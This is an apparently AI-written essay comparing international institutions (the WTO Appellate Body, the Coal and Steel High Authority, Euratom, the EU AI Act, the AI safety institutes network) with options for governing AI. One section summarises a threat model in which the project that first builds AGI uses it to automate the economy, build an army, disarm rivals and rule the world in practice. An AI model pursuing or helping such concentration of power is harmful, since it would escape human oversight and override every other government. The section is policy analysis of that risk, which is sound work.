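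Governments had created this system deliberately, but the judges went further than some governments expected. They settled the meaning of vague passages in the agreements and treated their earlier decisions as precedents. They also ruled repeatedly against a method the United States used to calculate duties on unfairly cheap imports. American officials of both parties complained that the judges were inventing obligations.

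Filling a seat on the Appellate Body required every WTO member's consent. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. On 10 December 2019 two more judges' terms ended, leaving one judge, who could not hear appeals alone. The Biden administration continued the block. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because no judges remain to hear the appeal. The EU, China and several others agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States does not take part.

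The Appellate Body had many of the advantages that neofunctionalists look for, including compulsory powers, growing trade and companies that gained from its rulings, but these did not protect it from one very powerful member. Ecker-Ehrhardt and two colleagues argue that international institutions become politically contentious because their authority grows, which fits this case well.

The European Court of Justice made bolder rulings in the 1960s and survived. European governments also have to agree on its judges, but judges stay in office after their terms end until they are replaced, so no government can empty the court by blocking appointments. A minor clause like this could decide whether an AI tribunal survives its first serious dispute with the United States or China.

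The High Authority lost its first big test even though it had not overreached. From 1958, cheap oil and American coal reduced demand for European coal, and unsold stocks piled up at the mines. In the spring of 1959 the High Authority asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. The ministers refused on 14 May, with West Germany and France, the two big producers, opposed to the plan. Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, disliked controlled markets and preferred a German duty on coal from outside the Community. De Gaulle, who had returned to power the year before, did not want a supranational body running French mines.

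The High Authority had the legal power, the expertise and a real crisis, but member governments preferred national measures, so it imposed no quotas. The Commission inherited the power, and in October 1980 ministers let it impose compulsory quotas on steel companies under the same clause. By then, steelmakers had failed for several years to keep to voluntary limits. The outcome differed mainly because governments had fewer alternatives the second time.

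### What happened to 76 organisations

Scholars remember these cases for their dramatic events, so the cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) tracks 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010. It scores delegation and pooling across six kinds of decision, including the budget, ordinary policy and the suspension of members. The delegation score measures how far secretariats, courts and similar bodies help to set the agenda and settle disputes.

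They also distinguish task-specific organisations, whose founding documents define the purpose fairly precisely, from general-purpose ones, whose purpose is open-ended.

| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | World Customs Organization, the physics laboratory CERN | European Union, Andean Community |
| Median number of members | 110 | 10 |
| New members per year, on average | 1.3 | 0.3 |
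| Policy fields gained since founding, on average | About 1 | 6.2 |

A typical technical body, then, gains members but hardly any new subjects. In Hooghe and colleagues' *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019), each additional policy field is associated with more authority, about 0.015 more delegation and 0.010 more pooling on scales from 0 to 1. At that rate, new fields would have added about 0.09 to the average general-purpose body's delegation score and less than 0.02 to the average task-specific body's.

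The result for pooling comes from following each organisation over time, so it does not contradict the 2010 figures of Hooghe and Marks, in which organisations with a broad remit pooled less than narrow ones. Broad organisations may start with little majority voting and still adopt somewhat more of it as they take on new subjects.

Haas was right that wider scope tends to bring more authority, but task-specific bodies seldom gain wider scope. Hooghe and colleagues explain why some bodies gain scope and others don't by the strength of community among their members, which they measure by similarity in religion, culture, location, political regime and legal tradition. States with much in common are more willing to sign an open-ended agreement. An AI testing body would probably not grow just because its founders gave it a vaguer mandate.

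Three other results in the appendix are relevant to AI, though the appendix does not apply them to it. Political controversy reduces pooling and delegation. Fifteen of the organisations require members' representatives to have professional or scientific qualifications, and these attract much less controversy than the others, about a twentieth as much excluding the World Bank. Expert bodies can therefore avoid controversy for a long time, but the data do not show that it harms them significantly less than other organisations once it comes.

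Task-specific organisations that deal mainly with a core state power, such as security, score 0.13 lower on pooling than those that deal with subjects like trade or transport. Among 34 organisations with a role in trade, the amount of trade between members had little effect on the organisation's authority. This second finding counts against Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's account, or at least suggests that the loop of trade, lawsuits and common rules depends on something that Europe had and most regions lack.

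The scores reflect formal rules, so an organisation might keep a high score after its court had stopped working. They also end in 2010. GIGA Focus (2017), a German policy series, reported that the formal authority of international organisations had grown significantly in recent decades, despite Brexit and Donald Trump's election, but the WTO's court stopped functioning two years later. Hooghe and colleagues warn that they have studied one historical period, the American-led order after 1945, and that their findings may not outlast it.

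### Organisations that keep meeting

An organisation can also survive for decades without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Gray examined 70 economic organisations that aimed for free trade among their members. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies", which kept operating without making progress towards their goals.

Gray used a yearbook of international organisations to see which were still active. Gray then used a standard economic model to predict how much each active organisation's members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors like a common language. If they traded less than predicted, Gray classed the organisation as a zombie. This is a rough test because an organisation can fail at trade and succeed at something else. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but sent troops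 into Liberia's civil war in 1990 and became an important peacekeeper. Few of the theories would have predicted that it would move from trade, a technical subject, to military force, a core state power.

Gray found that organisations did better when they could attract good staff and their secretariats had some freedom to act. Zombie organisations often rename themselves, as a Central Asian economic organisation did repeatedly over about twenty years. Few organisations in this sample ceased to exist, but over a longer period many have: 218 of the 561 international organisations founded since 1815 are gone. Technical agencies do comparatively well, and Gowan (2025) expects bodies like the Universal Postal Union to outlast more political parts of the UN. But the postal union's durability gives it no power over its members' other affairs.

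Keeping an institution going through a quiet period can still be useful. Gray's later paper, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), describes the organisation that European governments set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall aid. The organisation had little left to do when the aid ran out, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which compares countries' economic policies and advises on them. This was quite easy because the forum already existed.

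### The safety institutes since 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started as a technical body. Its 2024 mission statement described its members as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. Its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission.

Two of the most important members then changed their names. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links the British institute's change from "safety" to "security" to a sharper focus on national security. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network changed its name in December, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

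In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that the network had completed its first guidance document, meant mainly for independent testers. The document explains how to choose a test, make results comparable and find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it.

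| | At the launch in November 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Stated purpose | Cooperation on AI safety | The science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Members | Ten | The same ten |
| Common guidance | None yet | One document for testers, with more planned |
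| Access to unreleased models | Through individual members | Through individual members |
| Power over companies or members | None | None |

At least one national institute has gained deeper access to models, but this has not given the network access of its own. The British institute now tests frontier models with some safety filters switched off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. It has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

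Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains why members might want to keep such access to themselves. A leak could help a competitor or a hostile government, and companies might then withhold information. Thurnherr therefore advises the British and American institutes to share testing standards and definitions of AI incidents freely, but not to share unreleased models or pre-release test results with the whole network by default. This is sensible advice for keeping companies' trust, but it also means that an institute with better access has more to lose by sharing, which works against spillover.

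Encapsulation best describes the network's record so far. It still does much the same work with the same members, and its guidance is voluntary. The new name suggests a somewhat narrower purpose, but this isn't spillback because the network never had any authority to lose. The network also isn't a zombie in Gray's sense, because it has produced more guidance since the renaming than before it.

Two years is also very little time. The ILO had existed for 32 years when it set up its committee on union rights, and the nuclear agency had existed for 13 years when it got its first treaty with compulsory inspections of all nuclear material. The network lacks an influential group that wants it to have more power.

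Scientists might become such a group. In October 2026, 420 of them signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), prompted by that year's break-ins. They want an international body that sets best practice for containing AI models and records failures, which developers would have to report. Such a body would have more authority than the network has now. But scientists cannot move their business elsewhere or sue a government for breaking a trade rule, as European companies could. The network itself plans to issue more guidance, especially on AI agents.

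### The argument that an AI project could become a government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a much faster route from a technical project to political power. The project is the first to build AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

The project's governing board would by default decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI improved itself very quickly, the project might gain a large enough lead to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended it to become one.

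The argument depends on the builders being able to control their AI, and on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. A private company is the least likely builder to end up governing the world, because its own government could take it over. A joint project of several governments would be harder to stop, since it could control the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong rivals outside.

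Forethought therefore suggests that such a project should belong to a coalition of democracies, run under temporary rules and give outsiders large benefits. It also prefers fixed, weighted votes, because under one person, one vote, a country that could create digital citizens might gain control by creating more of them. The author calls these suggestions weakly held and the note a work in progress.

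The history of technical bodies does not refute this argument, because none of those bodies could enforce anything alone. The High Authority needed national officials to collect its fines. A project with far better AI than anyone else might not need national officials to enforce its decisions.

History is a better guide to the earlier question of whether governments would set up such a project and not interfere with it. In 1943 British scientists joined the American atomic bomb project under an agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt. Three years later Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing its atomic research with Britain. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and did not come close to governing the world, although an atomic bomb cannot run factories or design a better bomb.

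Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as an example of temporary rules, also gained no authority beyond its task. Governments founded it in 1964 with votes weighted by investment, which gave the United States about 61% of the vote at first. It ran satellites successfully and became a private company in 2001.

Present evidence on concentration is mixed. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At an ordinary pace of progress, a gap that small and shrinking would not give one project lasting control. But if AI sped up its own development enough, which is the situation Forethought considers, even a four-month lead could be decisive.

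The argument therefore depends mainly on the speed of AI progress, which theories of integration cannot predict. The theories do suggest how governments would react if they believed the argument. The 1997 proposal on trade in services failed partly because of worry about where it might lead, and far less was at stake. Governments outside an AGI project would have even stronger reasons to resist, and Forethought itself mentions theft of the model and military strikes. A joint project might quickly become a government if its lead came as a surprise, but a public plan would give everybody time to object.

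### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Single cases are too easy to explain afterwards. Neofunctionalists can credit the nuclear agency's staff for the 1997 protocol, and their critics can credit the Gulf War. A better test would take all the technical bodies founded in a certain period and record at the start which had compulsory rules, organised users and a secretariat that could make proposals. Neofunctionalism would pass if, after twenty years, those bodies had gained clearly more authority than the rest, even without a major shock. Researchers could extend the method of Hooghe and colleagues to do this if they also recorded whether the courts and inspectors were actually working.

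For the safety institutes, the strongest evidence for Haas's view would be if a government refused to require a common test and later gave in to companies asking for one. If the United States and China instead agreed on reporting rules by themselves and left the institutes' network to write guidance, the critics would have the better explanation.

It also matters which states an institution can bind. If the network gained the power to demand test results in Kenya, Australia and Canada, that would count as growth on any of the measures above. But the nuclear agency grew in much the same way, and its strictest rules applied to states without nuclear weapons. Making the American government hand over something it would prefer to keep would be a harder test of an AI body's authority.

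## How Europe has governed two strategic technologies: Euratom and the AI Act

Europe has twice written common rules for a technology that its governments considered vital to their future power. Euratom, which six governments founded in 1957 for nuclear energy, had strong legal powers but hardly used most of them. The AI Act of 2024 began as a product safety law, and since August 2026 it has allowed the Commission to order a frontier model withdrawn from the European market.

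### Why Monnet expected atomic energy to lead

After France rejected the European army in 1954, Monnet looked for a new sector in which to restart integration. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, describes why his circle chose atomic energy. Energy cost about twice as much in western Europe as in the United States, and at a conference in Messina in June 1955 the six foreign ministers predicted that the atom would bring "a new industrial revolution". The industry was also too young to have vested interests to defend. Monnet wanted a purely peaceful community in which France and West Germany would be equals. He thought the general customs union proposed by the Dutch foreign minister, Johan Beyen, was too ambitious and might endanger the revival of integration.

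The American government also saw Euratom as the more urgent project and worried that linking it to the common market would cause both to fail. Yet the common market became the core of today's EU, while Euratom soon became a minor body.

The choice of atomic energy looked like functional spillover, since the Coal and Steel Community's Assembly had asked in December 1954 for powers over gas, electricity and atomic energy. But in Haas's theory, integration needs organised groups that expect to gain from it. For the common market, these included exporters in every member country. A sector without vested interests has few opponents, but also few companies that will lobby for common rules. German industry opposed Euratom as French-style state planning and hoped to get reactors from Britain and America instead.

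### A bargain over the French bomb

France's nuclear programme was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's. The French government had secretly begun to prepare for a bomb and wanted a plant to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In February 1955 Britain refused to supply the technology because the Americans objected. Skogmar writes that French supporters of the bomb then took an interest in Euratom because France's partners might help pay for a plant.

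Monnet wanted Euratom to be exclusively peaceful, which would have ruled out a French bomb. His Action Committee, an alliance of party and trade union leaders, demanded this in January 1956. The French parliament endorsed Euratom that July by 332 votes to 181, but only after the government had promised that the weapons programme could continue.

The German atomic energy minister, Franz Josef Strauss, said that without Britain Euratom would consist of "five blinds and one half-blind", the half-blind one being France. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer overruled such objections. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, he and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, agreed that France could continue its weapons research and that Germany would get exceptions to Euratom's planned monopoly on nuclear fuel. Mollet also promised to work to complete the common market treaty at the same time. The deal did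 not include the joint enrichment plant that France wanted.

CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* gives the crisis more weight, because the threat to Europe's oil made both governments more willing to compromise. This supports the view that danger leads states to cooperate, but the danger explains the timing of the agreement better than its terms. To explain the terms, Skogmar uses Moravcsik's approach and adds the United States as a main actor. This works well here, since each government got most of what it cared about and conceded the rest.

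### What the treaty allowed Euratom to do

The Euratom treaty covers ownership, supply and inspection. Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives anyone who has lawfully acquired the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject mainly to inspection, health rules and the supply agency's right of option. The Community's ownership therefore amounts to legal title with a right to inspect. Adenauer had accepted common ownership only on the condition that holders had this right of use.

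Article 52 of the Euratom Treaty requires equal access to nuclear materials for all users and sets up a Supply Agency with the first right to buy what member countries produce. Under Article 64, the Agency also has the "exclusive right" to sign contracts for supplies from outside the Community. Users may buy elsewhere if the Agency cannot deliver enough or its prices are excessive.

Euratom's inspectors can enter any place where people handle nuclear material and see the records. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the company's nuclear material, and the Commission can also put a company under outside management for up to four months. Like the High Authority's powers, these apply directly to companies.

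Inspections do not, however, cover material that a country is specially processing for defence or storing at a military site. Of the six founders, only France had a use for this exemption. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so France could help to oversee the whole West German nuclear sector, while West Germany could help to oversee only the civil part of the French one. Governments' refusal to share core state powers explains the exemption better than any theory based on trade.

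### Why the inspections outlasted the supply monopoly

In November 1956, during the treaty talks, the US Atomic Energy Commission published its export prices for enriched uranium, which were low and the same as for American customers. A European enrichment plant now looked like a waste of money, and three experts whom the governments had asked to plan a nuclear power programme advised against building such a plant for the time being. France built its own at great expense because it needed highly enriched uranium free of American conditions.

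Uranium then stopped being scarce. Prospectors found new deposits and military demand levelled off, so the Supply Agency had the job of fairly sharing out a material that anyone could buy. President de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, also refused to let Euratom spread American reactors through Europe. Skogmar concludes that some of the supply and ownership clauses became "dead letters". France stopped applying the supply rules. The Court ruled in 1971 that they were still in force, but power companies have mostly negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the Agency for approval. The Agency has had more to do since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when some members urgently needed alternatives to Russian fuel.

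The inspections lasted because they suited all the governments that mattered. The United States wanted to know that nobody was diverting its fuel to weapons. In a 1958 agreement, it accepted Euratom's inspectors in place of its own, which it did for nobody else. West Germany's neighbours could check that it was keeping its promise, and in return it got fuel and a large market for its industry. France made no military concessions. Skogmar argues that checking on Germany eventually became Euratom's main purpose and remained so until Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

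This result fits poorly with neofunctionalism. Euratom had a common executive and compulsory powers, and its inspections succeeded, but they became encapsulated and did not lead to a common reactor industry or fuel policy. If an AI body followed the same course, its inspections could survive the failure of more ambitious joint projects, provided the main supplier of chips wanted the inspections, but they would not cover military programmes.

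### Plutonium compared with chips

Proposals to control AI through chips, such as Belfield's, treat chips as equivalent to fissile material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no input that governments can withhold as they can plutonium. It cites large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up.

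| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few plants can make them, though natural uranium is fairly common | Few companies can make them, though older chips can partly replace them |
| Traceability | Inspectors can weigh them and detect traces of radioactivity | Makers can number them, but a chip in a warehouse gives off no signal |
| Civil and military use | Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, and bombs usually about 90% | The same chip serves both |
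| If supplies stop | A reactor eventually runs out of fuel | Trained models keep working, and anyone who has them can copy them |

The article is clearly right about dual use, which is the most serious difference between the two technologies. A Euratom inspector who finds highly enriched uranium at a power station has immediate grounds for suspicion, whereas an inspector who finds 50,000 chips in a data centre learns very little until someone explains what they are computing.

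The article overstates the contrast in scarcity. Euratom's founders expected a uranium shortage and were proved wrong within a few years. Enrichment stayed scarce because it required enormous plants, which in 1956 used about 12% of all electricity generated in the United States. Making advanced chips resembles enrichment more than mining, since it also requires very expensive plants that few countries have. A supply agency for chips would be useful only while few countries had such plants, and it could lose its purpose as quickly as Euratom's did.

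AI Frontiers also argues that a single nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance. This makes chips easier to control in one respect, because the records can be less exact. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its accounts have to be extremely accurate. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so a register that missed a few hundred would still be useful. The tolerable error shrinks, though, as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

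### How AI became a single-market subject

Euratom has its own treaty, but the Commission had to base the AI Act on existing EU treaties, which contain no general power over AI. It relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the single market work. A separate article on data protection covers some of the limits on police use of biometric systems. The choice of Article 114 mattered because laws under it need the European Parliament's agreement but only a majority vote in the Council, so no single government can veto them.

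The Court of Justice enforced the limits of Article 114 in 2000, when it struck down a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because much of the ban did nothing to remove obstacles to trade. The AI Act therefore has the form of a product safety law, with technical standards and conformity checks, even where its real purpose is to limit discrimination or surveillance. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) describes this as a shift from supporting a common market to building a "common regulated market".

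The Commission initiated the AI Act. Its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2019 to act on AI in her first 100 days, and the Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021. It argued that national AI laws would otherwise divide the market, although hardly any existed yet. This is closer to cultivated spillover than to Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's loop, because the Commission acted before companies had run into the conflicts it foresaw.

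### The late fight over general-purpose models

The 2021 draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models. In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both promising developers, had lobbied against strict rules.

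Liberal intergovernmentalism would predict events up to that point, but it explains the outcome less well. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three represented about 47%, so they needed only one more country. Yet in the December 2023 deal they accepted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must document its models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group.

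The three governments won some concessions. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and openly released models are exempt from some duties unless they count among the most capable. But Parliament had to consent, and after more than two years of work few governments wanted to lose the whole law over one chapter. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it in February 2024. Parliament, a directly elected supranational body, had insisted on more regulation than three of the most powerful governments wanted, and the final law was a good deal closer to its position than to theirs.

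### What governments kept for themselves

The AI Act does not cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state, so the Commission had little room to propose anything else. The exemption also applies to private contractors.

The word "exclusively" narrows the Act's military exemption somewhat, because a developer that sells the same model to banks and to an army still has to comply for the civil market. Similarly, under Euratom, plutonium became exempt only when a government moved it into a weapons programme. But a government can order a separate military model, which the Act gives the Commission no way to examine.

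Governments made a similar exception for their own administrations in July 2026, when they gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They excluded systems that police and border authorities provide and systems used in the administration of justice. This is consistent with Genschel and Jachtenfuchs's finding that governments prefer common rules to common control in these fields.

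### The AI Office's powers in practice

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained three powers over general-purpose models, each more intrusive than the last (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can demand documents, test a model itself with access that may include the source code, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

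The Commission can use these powers without asking governments first, whereas the High Authority needed the Council's consent for production quotas. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before done so in connection with specific incidents.

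The office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a staff of 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. American pressure may be the bigger obstacle. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A recall of a leading American model would test whether the Commission can withstand such threats, which no treaty article determines.

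### The postponement of July 2026

In the same summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed a large part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" AI. This category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as safety components in some products. The regulation also made other changes, not all of which weakened the Act.

| Subject | Before the amendment | After it |
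|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The AI Act's own high-risk rules | Equivalent rules under EU machinery law by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it |
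| Systems built on a company's own general-purpose model | Supervision by the AI Office, with few details | Sole supervision in most cases, with detailed powers to inspect and fine |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | A ban from 2 December 2026 |

One can read the delay as spillback. The Commission proposed to postpone duties from its own law after companies had asked for a pause in 2025, and while the American government was attacking EU digital rules. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. For recruitment software, this gives companies another 16 months to release products that may never have to comply, though systems meant for public authorities must comply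 by August 2030.

The amendment can also be read as routine maintenance. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and late national authorities, and both were in fact late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing, according to which only eight of the 27 members had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Companies could hardly prove compliance with unfinished standards. The legal publication National Law Review warned against seeing the amendment as a broad pause, and the duties for general-purpose models went ahead on time.

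By Schmitter's measure, the AI Office suffered no spillback, since it lost neither scope nor level of authority. It can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For systems built on frontier models, these powers amount to what Schmitter calls build-up. Machinery makers deal with a different EU law, but their rules still come from the EU. The high-risk duties are harder to classify because the amendment postponed them. If the EU postponed them again in 2027 even though the standards were ready, spillback would be the better description.

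Neither neofunctionalism nor liberal intergovernmentalism explains the whole package. Pressure from companies and worried governments explains the delay, while the Commission's interest in new tasks explains why its proposal also included a stronger AI Office. The original Act was also a typical case of failing forward, since governments agreed on deadlines without ensuring that the standards and authorities would be in place, and then had to fill the gap.

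### Whether the rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can become global ones without a treaty. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms of it. Other governments may copy an EU law, as Brazil did with data protection, or companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because leaving the European market or making separate versions of a product would cost too much. The idea is attractive for international AI governance because it would not need the consent of the United States or China.

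Bradford's conditions suggest that the Brussels effect works better for some duties than for others. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so if EU rules lead it to test for a dangerous ability before release, customers in Brazil and Japan benefit too. But a developer can easily add labels for European users only, or keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handled images, citing unpredictable regulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta has not.

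Crum doubts that the EU's AI rules will spread abroad as its data protection rules did. Privacy law existed long before the internet, whereas nobody yet knows which AI rules work. Many of the Act's duties are procedures that leave the content to later standards and codes, so other countries have no finished model to copy. Crum expects something closer to what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance, with the EU learning from other countries as much as it teaches them. Governments would share broad aims, try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what works.

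South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, fits this description. Its "high-impact" AI category resembles the EU's high-risk one, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The July amendment fits only in part, because the EU revised its rules in light of experience, but mostly the experience of missing its own deadlines.

Experimentalism has its own weakness for frontier AI, because it works when governments can compare results and correct mistakes, and the gravest risks may not allow a second attempt. It also needs governments that want to learn from each other, but the American government currently treats much of the EU's digital regulation as an attack on American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels is looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, so the Commission may not be content to wait for its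 rules to spread.

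## Whether Europe's experience transfers to a world led by two rivals

Ernst Haas doubted that other regions could copy European integration even when the Common Market was doing well. In *International Integration* (1961), he described the nation-state as "in full retreat" in Europe but advancing in Africa and Asia. He asked whether the methods used in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok or Cairo, or at the United Nations in New York.

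### Three ways to settle a conflict

Haas's answer depended on how governments settle their conflicts. They can accept the lowest common denominator, which he thought typical of ordinary diplomacy. They can also split the difference, often with a mediator such as a secretary-general or a group of experts. Integration advances most when they upgrade the common interest, which means redefining the dispute so that a common body gets a new task in solving it.

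Suppose the United States wanted governments to report serious AI incidents within three days and China wanted 30. The lowest common denominator would be 30 days, and a mediator might persuade them to accept about 16. They would upgrade the common interest if they set up a joint centre that received alerts directly from laboratories in both countries and decided which were urgent. Neither government had asked for this, and it would give both less control than a simple deadline would.

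In Haas's view, western Europe could upgrade common interests because its members had industrial economies, and organised interest groups and political parties with close counterparts in the other member countries. The UN's members ranged from rich democracies to poor dictatorships and belonged to hostile blocs, so few groups could form alliances across all of them. Haas allowed exceptions to the rule that looser bodies reach only minimal agreements, such as conventions on recognising university degrees. But he concluded that integration outside Europe would "obey impulses peculiar to" each region and, as Ruggie and colleagues quote him, would not reveal any universal "law of integration".

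*International Integration*, an encyclopedia article by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, explains which tasks are most likely to grow. Haas wrote that the ideal task affects people's economic welfare, starts with specific goals, and is too broad to finish without new powers. Uniform road signs are specific but too trivial, and cooperation on defence spreads less readily than cooperation on trade. He thought that even totalitarian governments might integrate if they shared a clear ideology. Groups of states with very different leaders usually got stuck at minimal cooperation, and only suddenly discovering a common danger was likely to get them past it.

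By Haas's criteria, the United States and China have little to start from in AI. A shared vocabulary for testing models is about as uncontroversial as road signs, while inspecting laboratories that do military work is nearly as sensitive as defence. Certificates that companies need in order to sell their models abroad would be the promising middle ground. But American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so they would gain little from a certificate that Beijing accepted.

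Wolfram Hanreider, who wrote the encyclopedia's part on global integration, adds that states sometimes respond to interdependence by reducing it, whether to gain more freedom of action or to deny an opponent an advantage. American chip controls and China's effort to replace American chips fit this description well. Close economic ties between rivals can therefore produce a push for self-sufficiency instead of the demand for common rules that Haas saw in Europe.

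### What Nye and Mattli looked for

Nye's *Comparing Common Markets* (1970) turned this reasoning into a list of conditions that researchers could check in any region. Some describe the members. Their economies should be roughly equal, their leaders should hold compatible values, independent interest groups should be active, and governments should be stable enough to respond to each other's needs. The rest concern perceptions. Members should believe that they share the benefits fairly and that the outside world gives them good reason to cooperate, and the early costs should be low or hard to see.

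Perceptions matter separately because they can change while the economies stay the same. A government content with its share may come to feel cheated after an election or after a neighbour opens a large factory.

Nye did not think the model suited integration in which one partner's preferences largely decide the result, such as France's relationship with Monaco or the unification of Germany by force in the nineteenth century. But he also cited the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who found that peaceful communities of states usually form around a strong core. So a group seems to need a member strong enough to lead but not so strong that the others have no say.

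Walter Mattli made leadership more central in *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999). He argues that companies must first expect enough gain from a larger market to demand common rules. Governments can then meet that demand if the group has an undisputed leader. The leader provides rules that the others can adopt, and it can afford to compensate the losers. Common bodies that monitor and enforce the agreement help, but they cannot make up for the lack of a leader.

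Prussia played this part in the German customs union of 1834. It agreed to share the revenue by population, which gave many of the smaller states more than they had collected alone. But in 1866 Prussia went to war against several of its partners, and by 1871 it had absorbed or united nearly all the members in a German Empire. Any country that accepts chips from the United States or China has to consider that its supplier may later be able to dictate to it.

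### What happened in East Africa and Central America

Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania started with more shared institutions than the six founders of the Coal and Steel Community. Under British rule they had a common currency, a customs union, and joint railways, postal services and an airline. In 1963 their leaders announced plans to form a federation but soon gave them up. Haas and colleagues blame growing national feeling and rapid local development, which made each country expect less from a union.

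The common market survived, but Kenya had most of the industry and sold far more to its partners than it bought from them. A 1967 treaty was meant to correct this. It let Uganda and Tanzania tax some Kenyan goods, and it created a development bank that was to put 38.75% of its investment into each of those two countries and only 22.5% into Kenya. The bank's investments were small compared with the private investment that kept going to Nairobi.

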